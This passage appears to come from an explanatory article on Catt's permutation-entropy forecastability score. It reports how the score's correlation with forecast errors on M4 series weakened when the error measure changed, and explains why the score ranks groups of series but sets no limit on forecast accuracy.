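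The first version of the study covered 42,355 series from M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 mostly economic and business series. It used two forecasting methods, exponential smoothing and a neural network called N-BEATS. For hourly, weekly, monthly, quarterly and yearly data, the rank correlation between the score and the later percentage error was between −0.41 and −0.72, so series with more information tended to have smaller errors. For daily data it was only about −0.10, which Catt attributes to the daily errors all being small and therefore differing little.

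The current version, from August 2026, reports a much weaker link. It uses 47,992 monthly series and divides each error by the series' average change from the same month a year earlier. The correlation with accuracy is now only 0.11 to 0.13 for the same two methods, whereas the first version's figures for monthly data were equivalent to 0.45 and 0.47. (The sign differs because the new version correlates the score with accuracy instead of error.)

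The change in the error measure probably explains much of the drop, although the sample and other details changed too. Suppose a monthly series stays near one million and moves by about a thousand a month. Neighboring values contain a lot of information about each other, and almost any forecast has a tiny percentage error. Percentage errors therefore tend to be small for series with the persistence that the score detects. Dividing the error by the yearly change removes most of that advantage. Catt abandoned the percentage error for other reasons, mainly that it penalizes forecasts that are too high differently from those that are too low and can favor degenerate forecasts.

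With nearly 48,000 series, a correlation of 0.11 is clearly not due to chance, but it is too weak for Catt's score to be a good guide to the error on any single series. The score is more useful for comparing large groups. The median error in the highest-scoring tenth of series was lower than in the lowest-scoring tenth, by 29% for exponential smoothing and 37% for N-BEATS. Ordinary autocorrelation, which detects only linear relationships, did almost as well as Catt's score.

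The result can also depend on the forecasting method. When the forecast repeated the value from a year earlier, higher scores went with larger scaled errors. Catt traces this to the scaling, which uses the same yearly changes as the forecast. Repeating the latest value instead gave a correlation of 0.077 in the expected direction.

### Why a ranking is not a limit

These tests compare a score with the errors of particular models. A company with thousands of products could reasonably use such a score to decide which forecasts to work on more, after checking that the score predicts errors in its own data. Catt similarly advises recalibrating the groups for each new collection of series.

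Permutation entropy can't be converted into the lowest error that any method could achieve, because series with the same score can have very different lowest errors. It therefore doesn't set a limit on forecast accuracy, unlike the entropy rate, which Fano's inequality converts into a limit on the share of correct guesses. The median ecological series had a weighted score of 0.84, and the median forecast error was 19% of the range. The chaotic rule 4x(1 − x) has almost the same unweighted score, but its next value can be forecast with no error.
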